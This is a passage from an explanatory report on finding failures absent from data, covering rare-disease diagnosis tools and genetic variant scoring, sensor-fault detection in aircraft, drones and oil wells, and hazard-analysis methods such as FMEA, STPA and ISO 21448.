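Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the doctor does next. A doctor who is unsure may order another test or refer the patient, while one who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may start the wrong treatment. Chen and colleagues describe their analysis of confidence as exploratory, so it should be checked in another trial. They also call for safeguards against overconfidence before hospitals use the model.

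The trial has other limits. The cases were written summaries of patients with confirmed rare diseases, whereas most patients that doctors see have common ones. The physicians did not have to examine patients or choose tests, and they faced no consequences for wrong answers. The control group could not use a language model, so the result does not show that RaDaR helps more than a general chatbot would. The scoring accepted closely related diagnoses as correct, and the analysis left out the eight physicians who didn't finish.

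### Comparing DeepRare and RaDaR

The headline results of the two systems are not comparable because they come from different patients and use different measures. DeepRare's 57.2% is the share of cases in which it ranked the right disease first, while RaDaR's hospital scores are the share in which it ranked the right disease in the top five. However, Chen and colleagues tested both systems on three of their hospital datasets. The table gives the top-five scores from those tests; DeepRare's were calculated from the reported differences.

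| Hospital | Cases | RaDaR with full notes | RaDaR with coded symptoms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

DeepRare scored 21 to 35 points lower than RaDaR with full notes. The researchers attribute part of this gap to symptom coding, which can introduce errors and lose detail. RaDaR's results support this explanation. When it had only the coded symptoms, its score fell by 28 to 44 points, and it did worse than DeepRare at two of the three hospitals. A note might record that a fever returns every three weeks and lasts four days, but a code for recurrent fever would lose that pattern. The five physicians whom DeepRare outperformed saw only codes, so the same loss of detail may have lowered their scores.

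The test was not entirely fair to DeepRare, because one of its symptom-matching programs was unavailable and the researchers had only part of its database of similar cases. DeepRare can also keep the original notes alongside the codes, so its score may depend a good deal on its setup.

Who ran each comparison also matters. DeepRare came first in tests run by its own developers, and RaDaR beat it in tests run by RaDaR's developers. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), whose team includes developers of LIRICAL and Exomiser, found that the older programs were still more accurate than language models.

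The results may still be right, but developers know how to get the best out of their own system and may have less practice with a rival's. Chen and colleagues also report some results that don't favour RaDaR. On RareBench, a public set of cases with coded symptoms, LIRICAL put the right disease first more often than any language model they tested. An independent team could learn more by testing both systems on the same full notes from a hospital whose data neither has used.

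### Scoring variants in genes with no known disease

DeepRare and RaDaR depend on descriptions of diseases, so they can't be expected to name a disease that nobody has described. If the disease is genetic, though, researchers can look for its cause before it has a name.

A missense variant, a common type of genetic change, replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Everyone carries many of these variants, and most do no harm. *Proteome-wide model for human disease genetics* (Orenbuch, Shearer and colleagues, 2025) presents popEVE, a model that scores how damaging each one is likely to be. The model is built from two kinds of evidence, neither of which requires a patient with the disease.

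One source of evidence is evolution. If a protein has the same amino acid at some position in almost every species, changes there have probably been harmful, and natural selection has removed them. The models EVE and ESM1v use these patterns to score variants. But a variant can severely damage a protein that people can live without. The preprint *Deep generative modeling of the human proteome reveals over a hundred novel genes* compares MEF2C, a gene in which variants can cause disease, with a non-essential gene. On the evolutionary scores alone, the worst variants in the non-essential gene looked as bad as moderately harmful ones in MEF2C.

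popEVE therefore adds evidence about human variation from UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' genetic and health data. If hardly any volunteers carry damaging variants in a gene, people probably need that gene to work. A statistical method called a Gaussian process learns how the evolutionary scores relate to this pattern and adjusts them. After the adjustment, the worst variants in the non-essential gene no longer scored in the range that suggests disease.

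In a group of patients with severe developmental disorders, Orenbuch and colleagues found suspicious variants in 442 genes, 123 of which were new candidates. Their model can also rank variants using only the child's sequence. Geneticists often look for new mutations by comparing a child with both parents, so this helps when the parents' DNA isn't available.

popEVE's score can help identify a candidate gene, but it does not show what symptoms to expect or how to treat them. Harvard Medical School reports that it can help distinguish variants that lead to death in childhood from those that lead to death in adulthood. popEVE also scores only missense variants, so it would miss a disease caused by a deleted stretch of DNA. There is still little evidence from clinics. Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* cites one of the developers as saying that a clinician in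 Barcelona had used it to make several diagnoses.

### Finding a second patient

A damaging variant found in one patient may not be the cause of the disease, so researchers usually want to find an unrelated person with similar symptoms and a variant in the same gene. That person may live on another continent, so centres use matching services such as GeneMatcher. A doctor submits a candidate gene, and the service puts them in touch with anyone else who has submitted the same one. Matchmaker Exchange connects several such databases.

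Whether this works depends heavily on how many centres take part. Suppose a disease has 20 patients in the world, each at a different hospital. If each hospital has a 10% chance of submitting its case, the probability that at least two patients are in the system is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} - 20 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 61\%$$

With only five patients, it drops to about 8%. If the chance of submission rises to 30%, the figures become 99% and 47%. Wider participation therefore matters most for the rarest diseases.

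Two patients can have suspicious variants in the same gene by chance, so a shared gene does not prove that they have the same disease. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. If each of 5,000 unsolved patients had one suspicious variant in a random gene, a new patient with one such variant would have about a 22% chance of matching at least one of them by accident. Genes also differ in length, and longer ones produce more accidental matches. The patients' symptoms must therefore match too, and laboratory work may be needed to show that the variant is damaging.

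Researchers identified VEXAS syndrome by comparing the gene sequences of people with unexplained illnesses. Several of the men had changes at the same place in one gene. Hospitals had been recording the disease under other names.

### Going back to unsolved cases

Some patients remain undiagnosed even though the knowledge needed to diagnose them already exists. For example, a laboratory may have sequenced a child's genes years before anyone linked the faulty gene to a disease. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used a language model to re-examine 376 unsolved cases.

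For each case, o3 Deep Research received the patient's symptoms as Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms and a table of genetic variants, usually including data from both parents. It proposed an explanation and cited its evidence. At least two researchers reviewed each candidate, and a clinical laboratory had to confirm the variant before it counted as a diagnosis. In an earlier test on 51 solved cases, the model named the right gene and variant twice in a row in 48.

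OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that the work led to 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. The rate was 10 in 100 for children with neurodevelopmental conditions, 4 in 61 for neuromuscular disease and 2 in 200 for sudden unexpected death. It was highest for early psychosis, at 2 in 15, but that group is too small for a reliable rate. Seven of the 18 had already been diagnosed elsewhere, but the team's records did not include those diagnoses. Excluding these seven leaves 11 diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases.

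In one case, the model flagged a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 as a possible sign that a piece of the chromosome was missing, which would also explain the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. The deletion was not in the table of variants, but further sequencing confirmed it. The model had used knowledge of a known disease to identify it in a patient after the usual search had missed it.

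The study provides less evidence about diseases that nobody has described, because several of the variants were already in public databases as known or likely causes of disease. The model did identify a possible new link between the gene S1PR1 and vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment, but nobody has yet confirmed it in the laboratory.

The model's contribution to the yield is also uncertain because the study had no comparison group in which specialists reviewed the same cases with up-to-date databases but no language model. OpenAI notes that similar efforts to re-examine old cases also report single-digit gains. The researchers did not measure the time they spent on false leads, so the total time spent per diagnosis is unknown. OpenAI both took part in the study and reported it, and a grant from its foundation will fund the next stage.

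### What has to exist first

If a new genetic disease has only five patients worldwide, all undiagnosed, popEVE may still flag the gene, because it relies on the tendency of harmful genetic changes to be scarce in healthy people and in other species. It needs a patient's sequenced genes, but no data from earlier patients with the same disease. If the cause were an infection or a toxin, there might be no faulty gene to find.

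Matching cases requires a second patient with the same disease, and both doctors have to submit their cases. Once they publish a description, DeepRare can find it, and a team that returns to old cases may recognise a third patient. LIRICAL cannot identify the disease until a curator enters its symptoms in the HPO, and RaDaR's developers need a similar list before they can write synthetic cases. An ordinary classifier needs several diagnosed patients for training and others for testing, so it would be the last method to become usable, and may never be if the disease has only five patients worldwide.

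## How do engineers detect sensor faults that they have never recorded?

Engineers can often detect a sensor fault without a description of it because they know how the working machine behaves, whereas DeepRare and RaDaR need a description of a disease before they can name it. An airliner in level flight cannot lose half its speed in one second, so a speed reading that drops that quickly must be wrong, whatever has happened to the sensor.

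### Comparing a reading with a prediction

The usual method is to predict what the sensor should read and subtract the prediction from the measurement. The difference is the residual, and a large one triggers an alarm:

$$r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t, \qquad \text{alarm if } |r_t| > T$$

Here $y_t$ is the measurement at time $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction and $T$ is a threshold.

Airspeed is an aircraft's speed relative to the air, so in level flight it is roughly the ground speed plus the headwind. Suppose an aircraft has a ground speed of 230 knots and a headwind of 20 knots, so its predicted airspeed is 250 knots. The sensor reports once a second, its noise has a standard deviation of 1 knot, and the threshold is 4 knots.

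Noise alone would cross this threshold about once every four hours. Wan, Keviczky and Verhaegen (2016), in *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity Using Moving Horizon Estimation*, avoid isolated false alarms by waiting until a short-term average of the residual has crossed the threshold at three of the last ten time steps. A simpler rule, three of the last ten individual readings, would give these results:

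| Event | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Usually within 2 knots | Almost never |
| Upward drift of 0.05 knots per second | Grows to 4 knots in 80 seconds | Typically after a little over a minute |
| Reading frozen at 250 knots, steady flight | Zero | None |
| Reading frozen at 250 knots, aircraft gains 0.5 knots per second | Grows to 4 knots in 8 seconds | 11 seconds after the aircraft starts to accelerate |

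The drift triggers the alarm before 80 seconds because noise pushes some readings over the threshold. The frozen sensor is harmless in steady flight, but it produces no residual until the speed changes. Because healthy readings fluctuate, a separate check can find the frozen sensor sooner by flagging ten identical readings in a row as suspicious.

The drift is easy to detect in this example only because the headwind is known. In practice, the software has to estimate the wind, partly from the airspeed sensor itself. Suppose it corrects its wind estimate by 5% of the residual every second. The drift adds 0.05 knots to the residual each second and the correction removes 5% of it, so the residual levels off at 1 knot, well below the threshold. After ten minutes, the airspeed reading is 30 knots too high, and the software has treated nearly all of the error as a stronger headwind.

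Wan and colleagues address this by limiting the wind estimate. In their tests, the estimated horizontal wind could not exceed 120 knots or change by more than 15 knots per second. Once the estimate reaches a limit, it can't absorb more of the error, and the residual grows. On an Airbus simulator, the limits made the method more sensitive to constant airspeed errors above 5 knots but not to smaller ones. The limits would help little with the slow drift, which would take about 33 minutes to push the estimated headwind from 20 knots to 120.

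The prediction can also come from a neural network trained only on healthy equipment. *FactoryNet* (Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 948 recordings of a healthy robot arm to predict the torque at each joint from the commanded movement. On 12 categories of fault it had never seen, its residuals gave an average AUROC of 0.948. When the network predicted the joints' position and speed instead, the score was 0.613. An arm with an extra weight on it, for example, follows nearly the same path, but its motors work harder. The higher score is probably slightly too high, because the researchers compared several choices of input and output on the same test. But the gap is large enough to show that a residual can miss most faults if it measures the wrong quantity.

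### Why naming the cause is harder

Engineers need only a model of the healthy condition to detect a deviation, but to name its cause they also need to know how each possible fault would change the residuals.

One approach is to calculate several residuals and list which of them each fault affects. The resulting pattern is the fault's signature. Consider a drone that measures airspeed with a pitot tube, a forward-facing tube that captures the pressure of the oncoming air. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) describes another way to get the same quantity, from the propeller's power and rotation rate. The drone could then calculate three residuals:

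- **A:** pitot airspeed minus the airspeed expected from satellite ground speed and estimated wind.
- **B:** pitot airspeed minus the airspeed calculated from the propeller.
- **C:** satellite ground speed minus the ground speed calculated from accelerometers and gyroscopes.

| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice in the pitot tube | Large | Large | Small |
| Faulty pressure sensor behind the tube | Large | Large | Small |
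| Faulty satellite receiver | Large | Small | Large |
| Faulty measurement of propeller power | Small | Large | Small |
| Sudden gust, all sensors working | Large | Small | Small |

Ice in the pitot tube and a faulty pressure sensor have the same signature, so a technician can't tell from it whether to clear the tube or replace the sensor. The difference matters less in flight, because the drone should ignore the pitot airspeed either way.

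A fault missing from the table might produce a new pattern, such as large values of B and C with a small A. Engineers would then know that they had either an unlisted fault or two faults at once. The missing fault might also produce one of the listed patterns, and engineers would then mistake it for a listed fault. *Graph Neural Network-Based Semi-Supervised Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Marine Machinery Systems* (Lou, Atoui and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in trained classifiers.

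Every sensor is right during the gust, but residual A is large until the wind estimate adjusts. A drone that calculated only A could not tell a gust from ice. Engineers can't fix this by making A insensitive to wind because, as Wan and colleagues point out, it would then be insensitive to airspeed faults too. ispace's lander similarly mistook a correct reading for a fault when it rejected its altitude measurement above a crater rim.

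### Voting among three sensors

Airliners commonly carry three sensors for the same quantity, and their computers compare the readings. If the readings are 250, 251 and 205 knots, the median is 250, and the computers can discard the 205. This works without a model of the aircraft or any knowledge of what went wrong with the third sensor, as long as the other two are working.

If ice blocks two of the tubes, the readings might be 205, 206 and 250. The median is then 206, and a rule that discards the outlier discards the only correct reading. On XL Airways Flight 888T, the computers rejected a working sensor in this way because the two frozen ones agreed.

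Such common-cause failures can account for most of the risk even when they are a small share of all failures. Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors fail together on about 3 flights in a million. Suppose also that 1% of each sensor's failures come from something that disables all three, such as severe icing. That adds 10 flights in a million, more than three times the independent risk, and a fourth identical sensor would not prevent those failures.

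A second sensor is more useful if it works on a different principle from the first. Ice in a pitot tube, for example, has no effect on an accelerometer. However, the second measurement may be less accurate or need more calculation, so comparing the two may require a looser threshold. Extra hardware also adds weight and cost, so engineers often calculate the second value from sensors the aircraft already has, a method called analytical redundancy.

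Wan and colleagues used it to handle the case where voting fails. Their predictions rely on inertial sensors and avoid other air-data measurements, because whatever disrupts one may well disrupt the rest. In a simulated flight with wind and turbulence, two of the three airspeed sensors had constant errors of 5 and 7 knots, so a median would have been wrong by about 5 knots. Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors also drifted, at 1° and 10° per second. The method with wind limits identified all four faulty sensors, and found the airspeed faults within 0.2 seconds. Without the limits, it also raised false alarms on the healthy airspeed sensor.

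*Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation for robust air data sensor fault diagnosis* (Wan and Keviczky, 2016) tests the approach in eight simulated scenarios, including sensors that jammed or oscillated. The approach did not need training on recordings of each type of fault. It assumes that the inertial data are sound and that the fault produces a larger residual than the wind could. The tests do not show how often it would raise a false alarm in years of service.

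Sensors that use different measuring principles also don't help if their readings pass through the same faulty component. On Qantas Flight 72, the problem arose in the unit that processed the data, so another type of probe connected to that unit might have made no difference.

### Making the missing examples

Engineers who want a classifier to name a fault still need examples of it. Petrobras, Brazil's largest oil company, has combined three sources of oil-well data in a public dataset called 3W: real recordings, simulations and drawings by experts. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of examples of each kind.

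| Event | Real | Simulated | Hand-drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 594 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow instability | 343 | 0 | 0 |
| Hydrate (an ice-like solid) in the service line | 57 | 150 | 0 |
| Mineral deposits in the production valve | 36 | 0 | 10 |
| Severe slugging (regular surges in flow) | 32 | 74 | 0 |
| Unexpected closure of the safety valve | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Hydrate in the production line | 14 | 81 | 0 |
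| Rapid loss of productivity | 11 | 439 | 0 |
| Sudden restriction in the production valve | 6 | 215 | 0 |
| Abrupt increase in water and sediment | 4 | 114 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,119** | **1,089** | **20** |

These faults occur in wells rather than in sensors, but recorded examples are scarce here too. The real recordings come from 42 wells between 2011 and 2023, and only 182 of these recordings show one of the eight rarer events.

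The engineers made the simulated recordings by varying the settings of a flow simulator. All of these recordings represent a single well and contain no noise. They also simplified the hydrate blockage, simulating it as a valve that closes at a steady rate.

For the events that were both rare and hard to simulate, the experts sketched on paper how each pressure or temperature would change, marked where the event began, and scanned the drawings into a computer. Vargas and colleagues acknowledge that the drawings cover only well-known signatures and depend on the experts' biases and manual skill. Drawings can still be a useful stopgap. The first release of 3W, in 2019, had four real recordings of mineral deposits and ten drawn ones, and there are now 36 real ones.

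A classifier trained on a mix of real and simulated recordings could score well by learning that smooth curves indicate a fault. Every recording of normal operation is real and therefore noisy, while 439 of the 450 recordings of rapid productivity loss are simulated and smooth. Testing the classifier only on real recordings would expose the problem, but just four real recordings show an abrupt increase in water and sediment.

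*Unlocking Data-driven Solutions for Oil Wells Monitoring* explains that Petrobras deliberately left readings from frozen and miscalibrated sensors in the real data so that developers would have to build methods that can cope with them. Vargas and colleagues count 6,095 frozen variables, an average of more than five per real recording. Some of these may be readings from valves that stayed open. The labels describe the condition of the well and do not identify which readings were wrong.

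Another way to get examples is fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose. Le, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *RflyMAD*, did this with drones that have several rotors. Their software altered a sensor's signal by multiplying it or adding something to it:

$$y' = a\,y + b$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 5$ metres, for example, the barometer would read 5 metres too high. The autopilot responds to the false reading by making the drone descend. Le and colleagues recorded 256 simulated flights and 20 real ones for each of five sensor types: accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer, barometer and satellite positioning. The real flights included fewer severe faults because of the cost.

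Real flights include effects that a simulator may leave out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives friction, looseness in the joints and delays as examples. But when an engineer injects a sensor fault during a real flight, only the drone's response is real, because the fault is still a formula that the engineer chose.

### Do simulated faults resemble real ones?

Le and colleagues also tested whether simulated data could replace real data. They used a motor fault, a partial loss of thrust while hovering. Half the samples were normal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A network trained on 400 simulated samples correctly classified 63% of samples from real flights. One trained on 40 real samples got about 46% right, and one trained on both sets got 96% right.

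The simulation therefore helped only when combined with real examples of the fault. The 96% may also be too high, because the researchers selected samples at random, which could put moments from one flight in both the training and test sets.

Petersen and colleagues ran a more demanding test with industrial robot arms. They simulated six types of fault, including collisions, an extra payload and a gripper that failed to close. They trained detectors on the simulations and tried them on two real robots. No detector did better than chance on real faults. The simulator reproduced the robots' movements well enough that a model trained on it could often identify which stage of a task a real robot had reached. But faults showed up mainly in the motor current, which the simulator reproduced poorly.

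The researchers then adjusted the simulator to match the real motor current for one fault, an extra payload on one robot. The AUROC for that fault rose from 0.61 to between 0.91 and 0.98. But the adjustment required real recordings of the fault and did not carry over to the other robot.

The simulated faults may also have been easier to detect than real ones. Petersen and colleagues discarded 5,138 of 37,500 simulated fault recordings because the fault had left no measurable trace. Discarding them keeps a model from learning from meaningless labels, but real faults can be just as faint.

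Detectors trained on real faults recognised the types of fault in their training data but were close to chance on other types. By contrast, the network trained only on data from a healthy arm had detected faults without any in its training data. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different robots and methods, but it suggests that a good model of normal behaviour may be more useful for detecting an unrecorded fault than a large collection of other faults.

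### Naming a fault from its description

In zero-shot fault diagnosis, engineers try to identify a fault that has no training examples by using a description of it. They write a table of yes-or-no attributes for every fault, including the unrecorded ones. A model learns to recognise each attribute from the recorded faults, then finds the row that best matches the attributes it detects in a new case.

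Suppose a chemical plant uses water to cool a reactor and a condenser. Engineers have recordings of three faults: a sudden change in the reactor's water temperature, a sudden change in the condenser's, and erratic variation in the reactor's. They have no recordings of erratic variation in the condenser's water temperature. For a new case, the model gives the attributes "reactor", "condenser", "sudden" and "erratic" scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The last column shows the sum of the squared differences between these scores and the values in each row.

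| Fault | Reactor | Condenser | Sudden | Erratic | Recorded? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change, reactor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 2.58 |
| Sudden change, condenser | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1.18 |
| Erratic variation, reactor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 1.58 |
| Erratic variation, condenser | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | 0.18 |

The closest row is the fault with no recordings. The model learned about the condenser from one fault and about erratic variation from another.

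This method works only if someone has described the fault and every attribute that distinguishes it appears somewhere in the training data. The attributes must also look much the same in their new combination. If erratic cooling affects a condenser quite differently from a reactor, for example, the scores will be wrong. Two faults with identical attributes remain indistinguishable, like the two pitot faults.

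Researchers often test these methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. *Addressing Domain Shift via Knowledge Space Sharing for Generalized Zero-Shot Industrial Fault Diagnosis* (2023) uses 14 of its fault types. *Learning to better see the unseen* (2024) trains on 12 faults and withholds three, repeating the experiment with five random splits. Adding attributes to the table that describes the faults made every method compared in that paper more accurate on the withheld ones.

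Missing readings make unrecorded faults harder to detect. In *Zero-shot Fault Diagnosis under Incomplete Information*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2025) removed 10% to 50% of the data from bearing recordings. With 30% removed, a better network improved accuracy by 10.53% on one dataset. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025), a review, finds the approach promising but says no method has become dominant.

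### Building physics into the network

Engineers can also use physics to guide what a network learns. The review *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) describes several methods that focus a network on the frequencies at which a damaged bearing should knock.

Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization in Fault Diagnosis*, build in something less specific. Each filter in their network's first layer has to have the shape of a short, fading vibration:

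$$w(t) = C\,e^{-t^2/2s^2}\cos(2\pi \xi t)$$

Training adjusts the filter's width $s$ and frequency $\xi$, while $C$ sets its scale. A filter of this shape is meant to pick up the vibration from a knock even when the shaft speed changes.

The network then treats each known condition as a round cloud of points with a centre and a spread. It rejects a new case as unknown if the case is more than three spreads from the nearest centre. It also rejects the case if the distance to the nearest centre is more than 30% of the distance to the second nearest, because such a case doesn't clearly belong to either condition.

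In one test, Zhu and colleagues trained the network on a healthy bearing and on three sizes of damage to the inner ring. They withheld three sizes of damage to the rolling balls. They report an H-score, which combines accuracy on known conditions, $A_k$, with the share of unknown cases rejected, $A_u$:

$$H = \frac{2A_kA_u}{A_k + A_u}$$

The method scored 94.77%. Neither of the two accuracies combined in that score can be much below 90%, because the score could not reach 94.77% even if the other were perfect. But an existing method scored 94.40%, and both results varied by about half a percentage point between runs, so the test does not show a clear advantage for the new design. The change in speed was also small, from 1,797 to 1,772 revolutions per minute.

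The method can reject ball damage as unknown but cannot identify it. It assumes that data from an unseen fault will fall outside or between the clusters for known faults. The physics makes this more likely if the new fault also produces short bursts of vibration, but gives no similar reason to expect it when a sensor's reading slowly drifts.

### What the system does after an alarm

The simplest response is to stop using the faulty sensor, and Wan and colleagues estimate the airspeed from the remaining ones. Confirming a fault always takes some time, so Wan and Keviczky also reduce a suspect sensor's influence in the meantime. They weight each sensor by one divided by the square of its recent residual. If three sensors read 250, 250 and 254 knots and have recent residuals of 1, 1 and 4 knots, the third gets a weight of only 3%. The combined airspeed is 250.1 knots, while a plain average would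 be 251.3.

If no trustworthy sensor remains, the system can substitute an estimate. A drone with a blocked pitot tube could use the airspeed it calculates from ongoing propeller measurements. Other estimates get worse with time. If an aircraft calculates its speed only by adding up accelerations, a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the speed off by about 1 knot after a minute and 70 knots after an hour. Engineers therefore need to decide in advance how long the system may rely on such an estimate.

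The system can also shut down or limit its functions after a sensor fault. A factory robot can stop, and an oil well can close its valves. An aircraft has to keep flying, but its computers can switch off functions that depend on the lost measurement. The pilots then have to fly without those functions, some of which protect against a stall.

The last option is to hand over control to a person, who must be ready to take over and know which readings to trust. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic. The computers detected that the airspeeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The readings were valid again about a minute later, but by then the pilots had pulled the nose up too far and the aircraft had stalled. All 228 people on board died.

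## How do practitioners look for failure types that the data lack?

Engineers need a list of possible failures to plan a fault-injection test or decide what an aircraft should do after an alarm. Logs contain only failures that have already happened, so engineers also examine the design for ways it could cause harm. Two common methods, FMEA and STPA, can produce different lists for the same machine because FMEA starts from the ways each part can fail, while STPA starts from the harm to be prevented.

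### One airspeed probe, two methods

Consider a small fixed-wing drone whose autopilot holds its airspeed at 40 knots by adjusting the motor's power. The drone measures airspeed with a pitot tube connected by a hose to a pressure sensor.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. A team lists how each part could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. It then rates how severe the effect would be, how likely the failure is and how hard it is to detect, commonly from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide what to fix first. The drone's table might look like this, with invented ratings.

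| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitot tube | Ice seals the opening | The reading stays at 40 knots as the drone slows, so it may stall | Compare with the speed calculated from the propeller | 9 × 4 × 5 = 180 |
| Pressure sensor | Drifts upwards | The autopilot cuts power and the drone flies too slowly | Check for a zero reading before take-off | 8 × 3 × 6 = 144 |
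| Hose | Leaks | The reading is too low, so the autopilot adds power and drains the battery | Compare with the speed calculated from the propeller | 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 |
| Cable | Comes loose | The autopilot gets no reading | The missing signal triggers an immediate error message | 7 × 2 × 1 = 14 |

The engineers can now inject all four faults in a simulator, even if none has ever occurred on this drone. However, the table covers only failures that start with a broken part.

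System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works downwards from the harm. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe the method they helped develop at MIT. For the drone, it would go as follows:

1. **Losses and hazards:** The team names what it wants to prevent. One loss is an injury to someone on the ground, and one hazard that could lead to it is the drone flying too slowly to stay in the air.
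2. **Control loop:** The team draws the commands and the feedback. The autopilot sends power commands to the motor, and the pitot tube returns the airspeed. The autopilot also has a "process model", which is its stored information about the state of the drone.
3. **Unsafe commands:** For each command, the team considers four possibilities. The autopilot might fail to give the command, give it when it is dangerous, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
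4. **Causes:** The team works out how each unsafe command could come about.

One command is "reduce power", which is dangerous if the drone is close to its stall speed. That speed rises in a turn, because the wings have to pull the drone around as well as hold it up. In a level turn with bank angle $\varphi$, the stall speed is

$$V_{turn} = \frac{V_{level}}{\sqrt{\cos\varphi}}$$

If the drone stalls at 30 knots in straight flight, it stalls at about 42 knots when banked at 60°. An autopilot that reduces power to hold 40 knots in that turn will make it stall. The pitot tube, sensor, hose and cable all work and the airspeed reading is correct, but the autopilot doesn't account for bank angle when it chooses a speed. Limiting the bank to 45°, where the stall speed is about 36 knots, would prevent this stall.

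The FMEA table has no row for this hazard. A team could have found it by extending the table to the autopilot's software, if someone had thought of "target speed too low for a turn". An STPA team could also miss it if nobody thought about turning. STPA makes the team more likely to find it because they have to look for circumstances in which a working controller gives a dangerous command.

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas describe one such accident, the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, but unfolding the legs also produced false touchdown signals. Engineers could have expected these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. According to the handbook, the software responded to a false signal by shutting down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

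### Known and unknown driving scenarios

Car makers have a separate standard for hazards that involve no broken part. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers functions that rely on complex sensors and software to assess the car's surroundings. It applies, for example, to a camera that works as designed but cannot detect a pedestrian in glare, whereas a camera with a failed chip comes under ISO 26262.

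ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas. The examples here are invented.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car stops for a pedestrian at a crossing | Area 2: engineers know that low sun can hide a pedestrian |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered a pedestrian carrying a mirror, but the car stops | Area 3: nobody has considered the mirror, and the car drives on |

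Engineers aim to make areas 2 and 3 as small as possible. When they discover an unsafe scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2. If they then change the design and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario moves to area 1. They can also restrict the function, for example by preventing drivers from switching it on in heavy rain.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that automates part of the search. It generates scene layouts with features such as narrow passages and hidden objects, then runs them in a simulator. If the simulated vehicle violates a safety boundary, the system flags the layout as an area 3 scenario for engineers to investigate. As in NIST's method of testing combinations, such a search can combine only the features that the simulator includes.

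Finding 500 unsafe scenarios does not show how many remain. If dangerous situations have the heavy tail that Koopman described, the 500 might account for only a small part of the risk. So the standard also requires evidence about the scenarios nobody has found. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the manufacturer sets a limit on the remaining risk, tests against it, and keeps checking its estimate after the car goes on sale.

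If the limit is one unknown unsafe scenario per 100,000 km, then by the rule of three, a car would have to drive 300,000 km without meeting one to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. The test drivers would also have to recognise an unsafe scenario when they met one. If a car fails to detect a cyclist who is outside its path, nothing happens, and the drivers may never notice the failure.

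### A failure audit for a diagnostic model

A hospital can also list the ways a diagnostic model might harm patients. In 2022, Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed a "medical algorithmic audit" that adapts FMEA for this purpose. An audit of unseen classes would start with dangerous diseases missing from the training data and consider which label the model might give each one.

Suppose a model sorts photographs of skin into melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, cyst, bruise and eczema. Part of the audit might look like this.

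| Disease absent from training | Possible wrong label | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel cell carcinoma | Cyst | The doctor sends the patient home |
| Merkel cell carcinoma | Basal cell carcinoma | The doctor takes a biopsy, which can reveal the right disease |
| Angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels | Bruise | The patient waits for it to fade |
| Skin lymphoma | Eczema | The doctor prescribes a steroid cream, which may mask the disease |

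The hospital then collects photographs of confirmed cases, probably from specialist centres, and runs the model on them. Every label will be wrong, so rather than accuracy, the hospital measures how often the wrong label would lead to a dangerous decision. Doctors will probably biopsy a Merkel tumour labelled "basal cell carcinoma", but they may leave one labelled "cyst" to grow.

Testing a model takes far fewer patients than training it. If the model labels 12 of 30 Merkel tumours as cysts, the true rate of this mistake is probably between 23% and 59%, which is reason enough to change how the hospital uses the model. A pass is harder to interpret, because even if the model labelled none of the 30 as cysts, the true rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. Photographs from journals may also show unusually clear cases.

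Practitioners can also use the same photographs to test whether an out-of-distribution detector flags the disease, and to find problems with a diagnosis the model does cover. Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays, and reported in 2022 that it made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease.

An audit can use medical textbooks and Orphanet's catalogue to include diseases that the hospital has never seen, but not diseases that nobody has described. For undescribed diseases, the hospital could at least test how the model responds to a range of strange images, though it wouldn't know how closely they resembled the real disease.

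### How much do the lists miss?

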